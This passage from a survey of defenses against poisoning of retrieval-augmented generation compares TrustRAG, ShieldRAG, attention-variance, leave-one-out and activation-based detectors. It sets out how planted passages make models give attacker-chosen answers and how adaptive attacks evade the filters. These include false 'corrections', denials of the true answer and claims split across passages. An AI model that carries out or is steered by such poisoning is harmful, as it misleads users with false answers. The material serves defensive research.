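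Wang and colleagues found no general loss of this kind. With Claude, Astute RAG was more accurate than ordinary RAG on all four of their question sets, including the two where retrieval helped (PopQA and the biomedical set BioASQ). But those sets weren't designed to test facts that had changed since the model's training.

### Explaining which passages help

InstructRAG doesn't ask for a separate memory passage. Wei, Chen and Meng (2024), in *InstructRAG*, designed it to make the model reason openly about which passages are useful:

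1. The system retrieves passages for training questions whose answers are known.
2. A model reads each question, its passages and the correct answer, and writes a rationale: which passages help, and how they lead to that answer.
3. The developer either puts a few of these rationales in the prompt as examples or fine-tunes the model on them.
4. For a new question, the model writes a rationale of the same kind, which includes its answer.

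No person has to write the rationales. When at least one retrieved document contained the correct answer, 98% of the rationales were consistent with that answer. Llama-3-8B's accuracy on Natural Questions rose from 56.8% with ordinary RAG to 62.1% with examples in the prompt and 65.7% with fine-tuning.

Wei and colleagues designed InstructRAG to handle irrelevant or mistaken search results. A planted passage is harder to handle because it leads clearly to an answer, and the model is trained to look for passages that do. In Zhou and colleagues' tests with one planted passage on Natural Questions, InstructRAG cut attack success from 73% to 37% with Llama-3.1-8B but left it unchanged at 39% with GPT-4o. On HotpotQA with GPT-4o, InstructRAG raised attack success from 48% to 63%.

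### TrustRAG's conflict-resolution stage

TrustRAG first clusters the retrieved passages and removes suspiciously similar ones. Its second stage handles whatever remains, including a lone planted passage, which the first stage deliberately leaves in place to avoid losing honest text:

1. The model writes up to 50 words from memory, or says that it doesn't know.
2. It reads this text together with the remaining passages and merges the information that agrees. Its instructions are to leave out irrelevant or conflicting documents, as well as any that dictate an answer without giving context.
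3. It then sees the merged text and its own memory separately, with a warning that the external text may be untrustworthy, and answers from whichever seems more reliable.

Zhou and colleagues removed parts of the system one at a time. The table shows the results for Llama-3.1-8B on Natural Questions with one planted passage:

| | Attack success | Accuracy under attack | Accuracy, no attack |
|---|---|---|---|
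| Ordinary RAG | 73% | 26% | 71% |
| TrustRAG without conflict resolution | 50% | 43% | 65% |
| TrustRAG without the memory text | 34% | 50% | 64% |
| TrustRAG without the final comparison | 21% | 69% | 78% |
| Full TrustRAG | 9% | 82% | 82% |

Without the memory text, attacks succeeded almost four times as often, and accuracy on clean questions fell by 18 points. A defense that relies this much on memory is limited by what the model knows. When Zhou and colleagues planted five passages per question, TrustRAG's accuracy was 83% with the 8-billion-parameter Llama model but about 55% with a 1-billion-parameter one, although attacks rarely succeeded against either.

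These tests used a weaker version of PoisonedRAG, without the copied question that helps its passages rank highly. On Natural Questions, a single planted passage reached the top five only about half the time. Restoring the question raised that rate to close to 100%, but attack success with Mistral-Nemo-12B rose only from 11% to 14%, so the conflict-resolution stage still worked well.

TrustRAG did worse when the planted passages varied in style and reasoning. On HotpotQA, with five such passages per question, half of the text that survived clustering was planted. The attack succeeded 18% of the time, compared with 4% for the standard passages.

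The instruction to leave out conflicting documents and favour the most consistent ones is also risky when a fact has changed. In the Kazakhstan example, the news report would be the document that conflicts with the rest.

### SeCon-RAG

*SeCon-RAG* (Si, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) compares the structure of claims as well as their wording. A language model extracts the entities each document mentions, the relations between them, and the document's intent (the purpose of the text). From an honest page on the theme song, it might extract the entities Schifrin and *Mission: Impossible*, the relation "composed", and an intent to describe the music.

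SeCon-RAG's first stage has two filters and removes a document only if both flag it. One flags documents that are packed tightly together in embedding space. The other uses a language model to compare each document's entities and relations with those of a few verified documents, and flags documents that differ too much.

Requiring both flags protects honest documents from a mistake by one filter, but it also makes a single planted passage harder to remove, because the passage has no near-copies to form a tight group with. The published formula flags documents far from the centre of a cluster, but the accompanying text says the filter should catch those that are too close. The filter can work as described only if the inequality is reversed.

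In the second stage, the model uses the entities to check each retrieved document against its own knowledge, the intent to check that the document addresses the question, and the relations to look for contradictions with other documents. It drops whatever it judges unreliable before answering.

Si and colleagues report that SeCon-RAG outperformed earlier defenses on three benchmarks with five language models. Breaking a document into entities and relations makes a contradiction easier to find, but it doesn't show which claim is true. The extracted relations would make the disagreement between Nur-Sultan and Astana explicit, but the model would still have to determine which name is current.

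### Searching again with the candidate answers

The methods above have to settle a conflict using the passages already retrieved and the model's memory. ShieldRAG looks for more evidence:

1. It removes retrieved passages that share too few words with the question, or suspiciously many.
2. The model answers separately from each remaining passage, which gives a list of candidate answers.
3. For each candidate, the model rewrites the question to include that answer, and the system searches the corpus again. It excludes the passages that produced the candidates and applies the word-overlap filter to the new results.
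4. The model condenses the new passages into a summary of the evidence, leaving out irrelevant and unsupported claims.
5. It writes down what it remembers, then answers from the summary and this memory, without seeing the list of candidates.

For the theme song, the first search might produce both Schifrin and Williams as candidate answers. A second search for each could find a biography of Schifrin that mentions the theme, but no genuine page that credits Williams. The method relies on other documents in the corpus supporting the true answer. If only one genuine document states the answer, ShieldRAG excludes it from the second search because it has already produced a candidate.

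*ShieldRAG* tested the defenses against a mixture of three attacks, with five planted passages per question. A GPT-4o judge decided whether each reply matched the correct answer or the attacker's. The table lists Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy under attack, followed by attack success. The first row gives the model's accuracy without documents.

| | HotpotQA | Natural Questions | MS-MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|
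| No documents | 56% / – | 81% / – | 82% / – |
| Ordinary RAG | 10% / 88% | 30% / 64% | 36% / 66% |
| InstructRAG | 7% / 60% | 9% / 50% | 18% / 45% |
| Astute RAG | 39% / 44% | 64% / 20% | 70% / 23% |
| TrustRAG | 45% / 21% | 68% / 13% | 75% / 14% |
| ShieldRAG | 57% / 14% | 77% / 5% | 80% / 10% |

ShieldRAG did best on all three benchmarks, but it was no better overall than the same model with no documents. Its accuracy was one point higher on HotpotQA, four points lower on Natural Questions and two points lower on MS-MARCO. Even without an attack, ordinary RAG was more accurate than the model alone only on MS-MARCO. A defense can score well on questions like these by getting the model to answer from memory. The results are weak evidence of how well a defense works on questions that the model can't answer from memory.

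The table probably understates how well InstructRAG performs. InstructRAG answered only 26% of clean Natural Questions queries correctly in these tests, compared with 68% in Zhou and colleagues' tests of the same model.

The second search also contributed to the defense. On Natural Questions with five planted passages, removing the memory text lowered ShieldRAG's accuracy from 77% to 68% and raised attack success from 5% to 14%, though ShieldRAG still performed far better than ordinary RAG. Searching with one combined answer instead of several candidates raised attack success to 22%.

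Planted passages also reached the new evidence from the second search for 58% of questions, compared with 96% without the rule that excludes the earlier passages. The rule covers only passages that produced a candidate, so a passage that the first filter rejected can return in the second search if it passes the filter there.

*ShieldRAG* also tested an attacker who knew the retriever and the filter's thresholds and could revise the planted passages up to ten times per question. On HotpotQA, attack success rose from 20% to 27%, and accuracy fell from 56% to 51%. More than twice as many planted passages survived the first filter, but the later steps stopped most of them from changing the answer. This attacker adapted only to the word-overlap filter, so the test is weaker evidence of how well the second search or the final judgment would resist an attacker who adapted to them.

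### Falsehoods presented as corrections

To accept real updates, such as the news about Astana, a system has to let a single passage override older sources and the model's own knowledge. CorruptRAG, the attack in *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, exploits this by planting one passage that presents the correct answer as outdated and the false one as current.

With GPT-4o-mini and no defense, the two versions of the attack, CorruptRAG-AS and CorruptRAG-AK, succeeded on 97% and 95% of Natural Questions queries. A single PoisonedRAG passage succeeded on 69%. Three defenses failed for different reasons:

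- Telling the model to ignore instructions in retrieved text left attack success above 90%, because a false correction is a claim and not an instruction.
- A language model asked to detect malicious text flagged only 10% of the planted passages, along with 20% of the clean ones. It had caught 95% of passages that contained an explicit instruction.
- Adding correct texts to the corpus lowered attack success to about 80%. The same defense cut PoisonedRAG's success from 69% to 14% (the paper's text says 1%). It assumes that correct passages outweigh a false one, but CorruptRAG dismisses them all as outdated.

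*DenialRAG* (Zhurekbay, Liu and Li, 2026) targets the model's memory more directly, by planting one short passage per question that names the correct answer and gives a reason to reject it. Earlier attacks mostly avoided the correct answer, on the theory that mentioning it would help the model recall it. When the researchers removed the denial and left only the false claim, average attack success fell by 17 percentage points.

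They tested both attacks on 100 questions per benchmark, all of which the system answered correctly without planted documents. The attacker knew the correct answer but not which defense was in use. Each cell gives the attack success rate on Natural Questions for CorruptRAG-AK, then for DenialRAG.

| | No defense | InstructRAG | TrustRAG | Astute RAG | RobustRAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 77% / 89% | 74% / 86% | 70% / 53% | 51% / 77% | 16% / 17% |
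| Llama-3.1-8B | 66% / 88% | 60% / 81% | 53% / 50% | 34% / 52% | 18% / 18% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 79% / 84% | 41% / 46% | 66% / 48% | 20% / 33% | 13% / 12% |
| GPT-5-mini | 83% / 79% | 24% / 18% | 62% / 41% | 66% / 68% | 15% / 12% |
| GPT-5.2 | 82% / 69% | 20% / 19% | 72% / 36% | 4% / 8% | 20% / 15% |
| DeepSeek-V4-flash | 60% / 60% | 16% / 28% | 40% / 26% | 54% / 62% | 6% / 8% |

Zhurekbay and colleagues scored replies by string matching, which could inflate attack success rates for defenses that have the model discuss both answers. They didn't measure accuracy alongside these rates, so a low rate may partly reflect refusals.

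Astute RAG's results varied the most. It nearly stopped both attacks with GPT-5.2 but gave little protection with GPT-5-mini, and with DeepSeek-V4-flash, DenialRAG succeeded slightly more often with the defense than without it. Astute RAG relies on the model to judge which side of a conflict is more reliable. Both attacks interfere with that judgment by supplying an explanation for the conflict, and whether the explanation works depends on the model.

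TrustRAG relies on a similar assumption, that text contradicting the model's memory will look suspicious. Zhurekbay and colleagues suggest that this assumption fails when the passage explains the contradiction.

InstructRAG assumes that careful reasoning will expose a bad passage. The method seemed to help the newer models but did little for Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, against which the DenialRAG attack still succeeded more than 80% of the time.

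Some of these figures may not reflect the defenses as their designers built them. Zhurekbay and colleagues describe InstructRAG as adding sceptical instructions to the prompt, whereas the original gives the model worked rationales to imitate. Their version of TrustRAG cut the success of a single ordinary PoisonedRAG passage only from 56% to 47% with Llama-3.1-8B, while Zhou and colleagues reported a drop from 73% to 9%. The 47% is close to the 50% that Zhou and colleagues measured without conflict resolution, so that stage may be weaker in the rebuilt version.

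RobustRAG gave the most consistent protection on Natural Questions. The model reads each passage separately, so a planted passage can't discredit the others, however good its explanation. RobustRAG also assumes that the attacker controls only a few of the retrieved passages, which held with one planted passage. RobustRAG did worse on HotpotQA, where the DenialRAG attack succeeded 42% of the time with Llama-3.1-8B and 37% with GPT-5.2.

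DenialRAG and CorruptRAG-AK had very different success rates against GPT-5.5, which Zhurekbay and colleagues tested only without a defense. On Natural Questions, DenialRAG succeeded 44% of the time, about the same as a plain PoisonedRAG passage at 46%, while CorruptRAG-AK succeeded 76% of the time. On HotpotQA, the rates for DenialRAG, PoisonedRAG and CorruptRAG-AK were 44%, 46% and 91%, respectively. One possible explanation is that a stronger model is better at rejecting a claim that a fact from its training was always wrong, but can't tell from that training whether the fact has since changed. Checking for a change requires evidence from outside the passage, such as a verified date or a source the attacker can't write to.

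## Measuring how much each passage sways the answer

A planted passage that poses as a correction can pass a check of its claims, but to succeed it still has to change the answer. Some defenses therefore ignore what a passage claims and measure how strongly it affects the model. *Through the Stealth Lens* (Choudhary, Palumbo and colleagues, 2026) presents the main one, the Attention-Variance Filter.

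### Why a planted minority should stand out

Suppose a system retrieves ten passages for the question about the Mission: Impossible theme. Several genuine passages name Lalo Schifrin, and one planted passage names John Williams. If the model answers "John Williams", the planted passage must have influenced the answer more than any genuine passage did. Choudhary and colleagues argue that this imbalance shows up inside the model, and that an attacker can't easily hide it without weakening the attack.

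They state four assumptions:

- **Planted passages are a minority.** If they are the majority, several of them share the model's attention, none stands out, and the filter can miss them all.
- **The honest passages agree on the correct answer, and at least two support it.** If only one does, that passage may stand out, and the filter may remove it.
- **The defender can read the model's attention weights.** If the model is closed, the defender has to use another model's weights instead.
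- **The attack targets the content of the answer, using words that state or strongly imply the false one.** An attack that changes the style of replies or extracts private data may not leave the same trace. Choudhary and colleagues did not test such attacks.

The assumption about honest passages is often doubtful, because for many questions retrieval returns few passages that support the correct answer. High influence shows that a passage was decisive, but the passage may still be true.

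### The attention score

The filter takes the attention weights that the model gives to earlier tokens as it writes its answer, and averages them over all layers and attention heads (the parallel attention calculations within a layer). This gives a table A, in which A[i, j] is the attention from the i-th token of the answer to the j-th token of the input. The score of a passage z is

Score(z) = Σᵢ Σⱼ A[i, j]

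where i runs over the answer and j runs over the α tokens in the passage that receive the most attention. The normalized passage attention score (NPAS) is the passage's percentage of the total:

NPAS(z) = 100 · Score(z) / (sum of the scores of all k passages)

Counting only the top α tokens stops a passage from scoring high just because it is long. Choudhary and colleagues tried α = 5, α = 10 and counting every token.

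The attention score is only a proxy for a passage's influence, because a model can attend to a passage without adopting its claim. The researchers don't claim that attention measures cause and effect.

### The removal loop

The filter works as follows:

1. It has the model process all the passages and sorts them by attention score. This reduces the effect of position, because models give slightly more attention to text near the end of the prompt.
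2. It has the model process the sorted passages and calculates the variance of their NPAS values.
3. If the variance is at most a threshold δ, it stops.
4. Otherwise, it removes the passage with the highest score and returns to step 2. It also stops once it has removed the share of passages that the defender assumes the attacker controls.

Choudhary and colleagues set the variance threshold, δ, at 26.2, which was the mean variance for clean RealtimeQA passages with Llama 2 plus one standard deviation. If ten passages each score 10%, the variance is 0. If one scores 28% and the others score 8% each, the variance is 36, so the filter removes the 28% passage. When the other nine scores are equal, a passage has to score about 25% to be removed. In the main tests, the filter could remove at most one passage in ten.

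Choudhary and colleagues describe attention as a signal that needs no extra runs of the model. But the algorithm as written runs the model once to sort the passages and again to score them. After a passage is removed, the model also has to answer from the shorter list.

GPT-4o doesn't reveal its attention weights, so the defense used Mistral-7B's to choose which passages GPT-4o would read. This cut PoisonedRAG's success on short-answer RealtimeQA questions from 27% to 9%. The substitution relies on the same passages swaying both models. A passage that sways only GPT-4o might not stand out in Mistral-7B's attention weights.

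### A game that defines stealth

Choudhary and colleagues define stealth through a game. An arbiter picks a question and retrieves a clean set of passages. The attacker supplies planted passages within a fixed budget, and the arbiter uses them to make a corrupted set. The defender sees both sets in random order and has to say which is corrupted. The defender's advantage is

| P(correct guess) − ½ |

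Guessing at random gives an advantage of 0, and always being right gives 0.5. An attack is τ-stealthy if no defender with realistic computing power (formally, polynomial time) can get an advantage above τ.

Their own defender picks the set with the higher NPAS variance. It was right 78% of the time on average, an advantage of 0.28, on attacks that had fooled an undefended system. Its accuracy ranged from 99% in the best settings to 41%, worse than guessing, for PoisonedRAG on Natural Questions with Llama-3.1-8B and an α of 5.

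Showing that an attack is stealthy is much harder than showing that it isn't, because the definition covers every efficient defender and a single successful one disproves stealth. The game is also easier for the defender than real filtering, since a deployed filter never gets a clean set for the same question to compare against.

### Gains over earlier defenses

The main tests used 100 questions per dataset and ten passages from Google Search, one of them planted. The table gives accuracy under the PoisonedRAG attack, followed by the attack's success rate. The filter counted every token and is compared with RobustRAG's keyword method.

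| | RealtimeQA, multiple choice | RealtimeQA, short answers | Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, ordinary RAG | 62% / 30% | 50% / 23% | 52% / 9% |
| Mistral-7B, RobustRAG keywords | 55% / 6% | 55% / 6% | 49% / 1% |
| Mistral-7B, Attention-Variance Filter | 74% / 8% | 57% / 9% | 53% / 4% |
| GPT-4o, ordinary RAG | 44% / 25% | 56% / 27% | 56% / 5% |
| GPT-4o, RobustRAG keywords | 63% / 4% | 63% / 4% | 60% / 1% |
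| GPT-4o, Attention-Variance Filter | 51% / 7% | 61% / 9% | 59% / 2% |

With Mistral-7B, the filter was more accurate than the keyword method because the model could still read whole passages, but with GPT-4o the keyword method did better on both measures. The filter's largest gain came with Mistral-7B on multiple-choice questions under a prompt injection attack, where accuracy was 77% with the filter and 57% with keywords.

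That comparison probably makes the filter look better than it should. RobustRAG's designers used voting rather than keywords for multiple-choice questions, and even their certified accuracy with Mistral-7B was 71%. On clean short-answer RealtimeQA questions, Choudhary and colleagues measured 56% accuracy for the keyword method, 15 points below the designers' result.

On clean questions, the filter lowered accuracy by 4 to 6 points on average. It removed a passage from 24% of clean sets, and from 36% on Natural Questions. Losing one clean passage in ten usually does little harm, so Choudhary and colleagues accepted more false positives to miss fewer planted passages.

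The filter leaves the rest of the system unchanged, so it can run before another defense. Combining it with the keyword method cut average attack success to 1.2%, but accuracy stayed close to that of the keyword method alone. With Mistral-7B on multiple-choice questions under prompt injection, accuracy was 58% with both defenses and 79% with the filter alone.

The planted passages may also have been easier to spot than usual. Choudhary and colleagues repeated the malicious text twice in each PoisonedRAG passage, so these passages were about twice as long as the honest ones. Kumar and Sahaym list this repetition as a cue a detector could use. Extra length alone can also raise a passage's score when the filter counts every token. On multiple-choice questions with Llama 2, the variance test identified 99% of the corrupted sets when it counted every token, but 70% when it counted only the top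 five. Length can't explain all the results, though, because the filter also caught prompt injection passages of ordinary length.

Choudhary and colleagues tried a cruder rule, removing whichever passage a reranker judged most relevant, and it sometimes worked as well as the filter. On short-answer RealtimeQA questions with Mistral-7B, PoisonedRAG succeeded 5% of the time against this rule and 9% against the filter. But the rule would also remove the most relevant passage from every clean set.

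The filter weakened as the share of planted passages grew. When four of ten passages were planted, the PoisonedRAG attack succeeded on 33% of multiple-choice questions, averaged over the models tested.

Separate experiments support the link between planted text and concentrated attention. In *When Context Bites*, Ren, Luo and colleagues (2026) replaced two of five honest passages with planted ones and found that the model's attention became less evenly spread. Their detector, D-SCAN, a simple classifier trained on attention patterns, reached an AUROC of 0.83 to 0.93 on three multi-hop benchmarks. But the planted passages were longer than the honest ones, and Kumar and Sahaym found that word count alone separated the two with an AUROC of 0.999. D-SCAN also detected many attacks that failed to change the answer, which is useful for a defender but means that attention partly reflects something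 other than influence on the answer.

### Attacks designed to avoid attention

Choudhary and colleagues built adaptive attacks that tried to produce the false answer while keeping attention evenly spread. They tested two versions on Llama 2 and Mistral-7B, with 20 questions from each of three datasets. The attacks succeeded 22% of the time on average and 35% at most (seven of 20 questions). The researchers favoured questions on which an ordinary attack had already worked, so the sample wasn't random.

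They regard these attacks as an extreme case rather than a practical threat. The attacker needed full access to the language model, the retriever and the corpus, and had to know exactly which honest passages the system would retrieve. Each planted passage worked for one question, one model and one retrieved set. In the slowest setting, producing a single passage took about 5.2 hours on an Nvidia H100 graphics processor, and the full set of 20 took 4.3 days. This was about a thousand times as long as the original PoisonedRAG attack.

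These drawbacks apply to one way of attacking the filter, and a later attack avoided most of them. *InceptionRAG* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) broke the assumption that a single passage links the question to the false answer by splitting the claim across two passages that the model had to combine. One part of the attack took the filter into account, but the attacker saw only the system's replies and sent at most 25 queries per target question. The table shows attack success with Gemini 2.0 Flash and two planted passages among ten.

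| | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | MS-MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG, no defense | 32% | 76% | 51% |
| PoisonedRAG, Attention-Variance Filter | 17% | 49% | 37% |
| InceptionRAG, no defense | 88% | 90% | 83% |
| InceptionRAG, Attention-Variance Filter | 72% | 75% | 60% |

An adaptive attacker can therefore exceed the 35% maximum that Choudhary and colleagues measured. The two studies used different models and numbers of planted passages, so the gap between 35% and 75% isn't a direct measure of which attack is stronger. Even so, the newer attack needed far less access and succeeded more often.

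Zhang and colleagues also found that stronger models were more vulnerable. The attack succeeded 46% of the time on Natural Questions against an undefended Llama-2-7B, which often failed to connect the two passages. They propose isolating the documents from one another, much as RobustRAG does.

### Leaving out one passage at a time

A defender can measure influence more directly by removing a passage and checking whether the answer changes. RAGuard-ZKIP does this in its second layer, after the retriever training that forms its first. Kumar and colleagues have the model answer once from all k passages and then once more with each passage left out. Each passage i gets the score

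Aᵢ = (1 − sᵢ) + λ · max(0, ΔHᵢ)

Here sᵢ is the cosine similarity between the embeddings of two answers, one generated with all the passages and one without passage i. ΔHᵢ is the drop in the model's uncertainty, estimated from its token probabilities, when passage i is removed, and λ is 0.5. The filter removes the highest-scoring passage, and the model answers again.

Suppose the model answers "John Williams" from five passages but "Lalo Schifrin" without the planted one. If the two answers have a similarity of 0.4, the planted passage scores at least 0.6. Removing any other passage doesn't change the answer, so the others score 0 if removing them doesn't lower uncertainty either.

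An honest passage can get a high score in the same way. If only one passage names Schifrin, leaving it out may change the answer to "I don't know". Kumar and colleagues expect the uncertainty term to distinguish planted passages from honest ones, because removing a planted passage should make the model more certain. But Ren and colleagues found that models were often more confident in poisoned answers than in clean ones. Removing a planted passage could therefore increase uncertainty, in which case the term would add nothing. Kumar and colleagues had not finished testing how much each term contributes.

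In their tests on Natural Questions, no attacks succeeded with the filter at either 10% or 30% poisoning. Without a defense, between 3% and 10% of attacks succeeded across the poisoning levels tested, so the filter had few successful attacks to stop. Each condition ran only once, and even in the largest, zero successes in 190 attempts is consistent with a true success rate of about 1.6%.

The filter needs six model calls to score five passages. On a local model, the five calls that each leave out one passage can run as a batch, which cuts the waiting time to roughly that of two generations. An operator who pays per call still pays for all six. At 30% poisoning, the filter sometimes removed the correct passage, which lowered the share of questions with that passage in the top five from 32% to 27%.

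The filter's main weakness is repeated claims. If two planted passages both name Williams, leaving out either one doesn't change the answer, so both look harmless. Kumar and colleagues describe a version that removes passages one at a time and repeats the test, but they give no results for it. They did not test the filter against PoisonedRAG, whose passages repeat one claim, or against an adaptive attacker.

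### Reading the model's activations

*RevPRAG* (Tan, Luan and colleagues, 2024) looks for signs of poisoning in activations, as CEG-RAG does, but it uses activations from the model that writes the answer instead of from a reranker. The researchers recorded the activations across every layer at the last token of the prompt, just before the model began its answer. They trained a neural network to place activations from correct answers close together and those from poisoned answers further away. For a new answer, the detector finds the nearest of about 100 labelled examples and gives the answer the same label.

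The RevPRAG detector caught 97% to nearly 100% of poisoned answers on three benchmarks and five models, from GPT2-XL to Llama-3-8B. It wrongly flagged about 1% of correct answers in most tests, and up to 7% on HotpotQA. The results were similar whether one or all five of the retrieved passages were planted, so RevPRAG doesn't depend on most of the passages being genuine. Once trained, it takes about two milliseconds per answer.

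Tan and colleagues compared correct answers given from accurate passages with false answers given from planted ones. Neither group includes ordinary mistakes, such as a wrong answer based on an irrelevant page, so the false-positive rate doesn't show whether the detector would flag them. Ren and colleagues got much weaker results, an AUROC of 0.71 to 0.75, when they tested RevPRAG on multi-hop questions with two planted passages in five.

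RevPRAG needs access to the model's internals and labelled examples of poisoned answers. It flags a poisoned answer without identifying the passage responsible, so the system has to withhold the answer or use another method to repair it. Tan and colleagues did not test it against an adaptive attacker, although they acknowledge that releasing their code could lead to adaptive attacks.

### Influential words that recur

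TRACE, like the filters that cluster passages, relies on planted passages repeating one another. It looks for the repetition among the words that affect the model most. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution*, calculate a token's influence as

Influence(xᵢ) = ‖∇ₓᵢ log P(y | x₁ … xₙ)‖₂

where xᵢ is the token's embedding and y is a fixed phrase, "Yes, the answer is:". The value shows how much a small change to the token would alter the probability of that phrase. TRACE finds the five most influential tokens in each passage, leaving out punctuation, common words and words from the question. If the same word or phrase appears among them in enough passages, TRACE repeats the calculation with that phrase as y. It raises an alarm if influential words again recur across passages.

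In the Mission: Impossible example, "Williams" would probably be among the most influential words in each of five planted passages. TRACE could then warn the operator before the model answers and show which answer the attacker seems to want.

With five planted passages per question, TRACE caught about 88% of poisoned sets in its balanced setting and wrongly flagged 13% of clean ones. A more sensitive setting caught over 90% with nearly all models. Each check took about one second with two of the models and nine with a third. The false alarms matter because attacks are rare. If one question in a thousand were under attack, the balanced setting would produce about 130 false alarms for each real attack. Chen and colleagues therefore recommend TRACE as a first screen, followed by a closer check.

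TRACE also raises false alarms when genuine passages agree. It flagged 39% of clean sets in which at least three genuine passages supported the correct answer, though this test used only 17 questions. The Attention-Variance Filter works best in this situation because it relies on agreement among the genuine passages.

The two methods also fail against different numbers of planted passages. TRACE needs an influential phrase to recur, so it isn't designed to catch a single planted passage, the case on which the Attention-Variance Filter was mainly tested. Chen and colleagues did not test an adaptive attacker, who could avoid the conditions they validated by planting fewer passages or wording the false answer differently in each. If two of five retrieved passages were planted, they would fall short of the three that TRACE requires even in its more sensitive setting. At that share, 40%, a third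 of PoisonedRAG attacks got past the Attention-Variance Filter.

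## How the defenses compare, and what the tests miss

Most results so far come from the researchers who designed each defense, using their own choice of models, questions and planted passages. *Protection Is Not One Event* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 118 studies that tried to protect RAG systems from poisoning, data leaks and other threats. In 108 of them (92%), the new method improved protection, but only one study got a good rating for independent testing. TrustRAG did far worse when other researchers rebuilt it than in its designers' own tests. A fair comparison has to run every defense in the same set-up.

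### Seven defenses in one benchmark

RAG Security Bench tests seven defenses. Zhang and colleagues used 100 target questions per dataset and planted five passages for each question. GPT-4o-mini answered from the top five passages and also judged whether each reply gave the correct answer or the attacker's. The table shows attack success on Natural Questions, and then accuracy under attack. With no planted passages and no defense, accuracy was 82%.

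| | PoisonedRAG (black-box) | CorruptRAG-AK |
|---|---|---|
| No defense | 62% / 27% | 88% / 4% |
| Paraphrasing | 62% / 25% | 83% / 4% |
| Embedding-norm filter | 61% / 27% | 89% / 4% |
| Perplexity filter | 60% / 27% | 89% / 4% |
| Astute RAG | 58% / 39% | 69% / 23% |
| InstructRAG | 57% / 39% | 62% / 37% |
| RobustRAG | 31% / 43% | 26% / 46% |
| TrustRAG | 5% / 68% | 4% / 70% |

The perplexity and embedding-norm filters did almost nothing. Both missed essentially every PoisonedRAG passage and removed no honest ones, so their thresholds were evidently too lenient to have any effect. A stricter threshold might have caught more, though in other tests strict perplexity filters removed many honest passages. (The benchmark also lists a miss rate of 0% for the perplexity filter against CorruptRAG-AK. That must be a mistake, because the attack still succeeded 89% of the time.)

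Astute RAG and InstructRAG improved accuracy but only slightly reduced PoisonedRAG's success. They worked much better against attacks that try to make the system refuse to answer. One of those attacks succeeded 87% of the time with no defense and at most 1% of the time with either method.

#### RobustRAG outside its certificate

With five retrieved passages, RobustRAG's certificate can cover at most two planted ones. In this test, an average of 4.8 of the five were planted, so the 31% result doesn't contradict the certificate.

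RobustRAG still halved attack success when the model had so little honest text to work with, and the reason is less clear. Writing the final answer from keywords alone may let the model fall back on what it learned in training. The effect was smaller when Dahal and Xiong planted five passages per question and ran an adapted version with Llama-3-8B, where replies endorsing the false answer fell from 59 to 47 in 100. An operator therefore shouldn't expect RobustRAG to halve attack success when most of the retrieved passages are planted.

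#### The cost of TrustRAG's protection

TrustRAG kept attack success low, but its accuracy was 68%, 14 points below the undefended system's accuracy without an attack. The gap was larger on HotpotQA, at 60% compared with 92%. TrustRAG's clustering stage removed nearly all the planted passages. Since these were most of what the system had retrieved, the model had little left to read and must have answered many questions from memory. This would explain why accuracy on Natural Questions stayed between 68% and 72% against all seven attacks that aimed for a false answer.

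When the corpus contained thirty added correct texts for each question, TrustRAG lowered accuracy from 89% to 73% and gave no extra protection against PoisonedRAG, which succeeded 3% of the time with or without it. Zhang and colleagues found in TrustRAG's logs that the clustering stage often removed every retrieved passage, even when none was malicious. The added texts were probably similar enough to look like a coordinated attack.

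None of the passages planted by Phantom, an attack that tries to cause refusals, reached the top five on Natural Questions, so its results also give a rough measure of how much each defense lowers accuracy on honest passages. Accuracy on Phantom's target questions was 99% with no defense, 98% with InstructRAG, 95% with Astute RAG, 84% with RobustRAG and 82% with TrustRAG.

#### How the ranking depends on the number planted

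The benchmark's use of five planted passages favors TrustRAG. When the DenialRAG paper tested a single CorruptRAG-AK passage, also on Natural Questions with GPT-4o-mini, TrustRAG did worse than InstructRAG, Astute RAG and RobustRAG. Part of the difference may come from how the paper rebuilt the defenses, but the number of planted passages clearly matters too, because TrustRAG's clustering stage is designed to ignore a lone passage.

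### The copied question

PoisonedRAG's released code puts the target question at the start of every planted passage. In the running example, each passage would begin "Who wrote the theme song for Mission: Impossible?" and then credit John Williams. Ordinary documents rarely contain a user's exact question, so a filter can score well just by detecting the copied question.

Kumar and Sahaym measured how much filters depend on this cue. They deleted the copied question from the original planted passages for Natural Questions and changed nothing else. Each filter then judged the same kind of set, ten passages retrieved for a question from a corpus of about 24,000. The table shows each filter's miss rate, then its false-positive rate.

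| | Question included | Question removed |
|---|---|---|
| Check for the copied question only | 0% / 3% | 88% / 2% |
| RAGuard (Cheng et al.) | 19% / 7% | 76% / 6% |
| Perplexity filter | 100% / 1% | 100% / 1% |
| TrustRAG's clustering stage | 0% / 15% | 7% / 15% |
| RAGDefender | 5% / 3% | 17% / 12% |
| Contradiction test from ReliabilityRAG | 94% / 46% | 87% / 39% |

The check in the first row does little more than look for the user's question inside the passage, so it isn't a real defense. It still beat RAGuard (Cheng et al.) on the original passages, with fewer misses and fewer false alarms. A high detection rate on such passages is therefore weak evidence that a filter can recognise anything about an attack other than the presence of the question.

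When the planted passages did not include the copied question, RAGuard (Cheng et al.) missed four times as many of them. Its AUROC fell from 0.953 to 0.758, so changing its thresholds would not have restored its performance. In this small corpus, 93% of the planted passages still reached the top ten, compared with 99% when they included the question.

#### Reruns with the original code

Most of the filters in that table are Kumar and Sahaym's own versions, but they also ran the released code for TrustRAG's clustering stage and for RAGDefender. With five planted and five honest passages per question, TrustRAG's code removed 99.6% of the planted passages when they included a copy of the question and 98.0% when they didn't. RAGDefender's code removed 88% with the question and 83% without it. Even without the question, five passages written to support the same false answer resemble one another.

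Deleting the question changed what the retriever returned. When the system kept only the five passages with the highest retrieval scores, planted ones took an average of 4.79 places with the question and 2.40 without it. These averages, about 96% and 48% of the five places, match what the original PoisonedRAG study measured. With the question included, all five passages were planted for 86 of the 100 questions, and TrustRAG left the model with nothing to read for 84. Because TrustRAG discarded every passage in most cases, its 99% removal rate is not evidence of careful filtering.

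When fewer planted passages reached the top five, both filters removed a smaller share of them. TrustRAG's share fell from 99% to 85%, and RAGDefender's from 71% to 60%. RAGDefender still let through fewer planted passages per question (0.97 instead of 1.37) because fewer had been retrieved. An attacker who leaves the question out of the planted passages to avoid filters therefore gets fewer of them retrieved. In the original study, such passages still succeeded on most questions against the undefended system.

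#### The contradiction test

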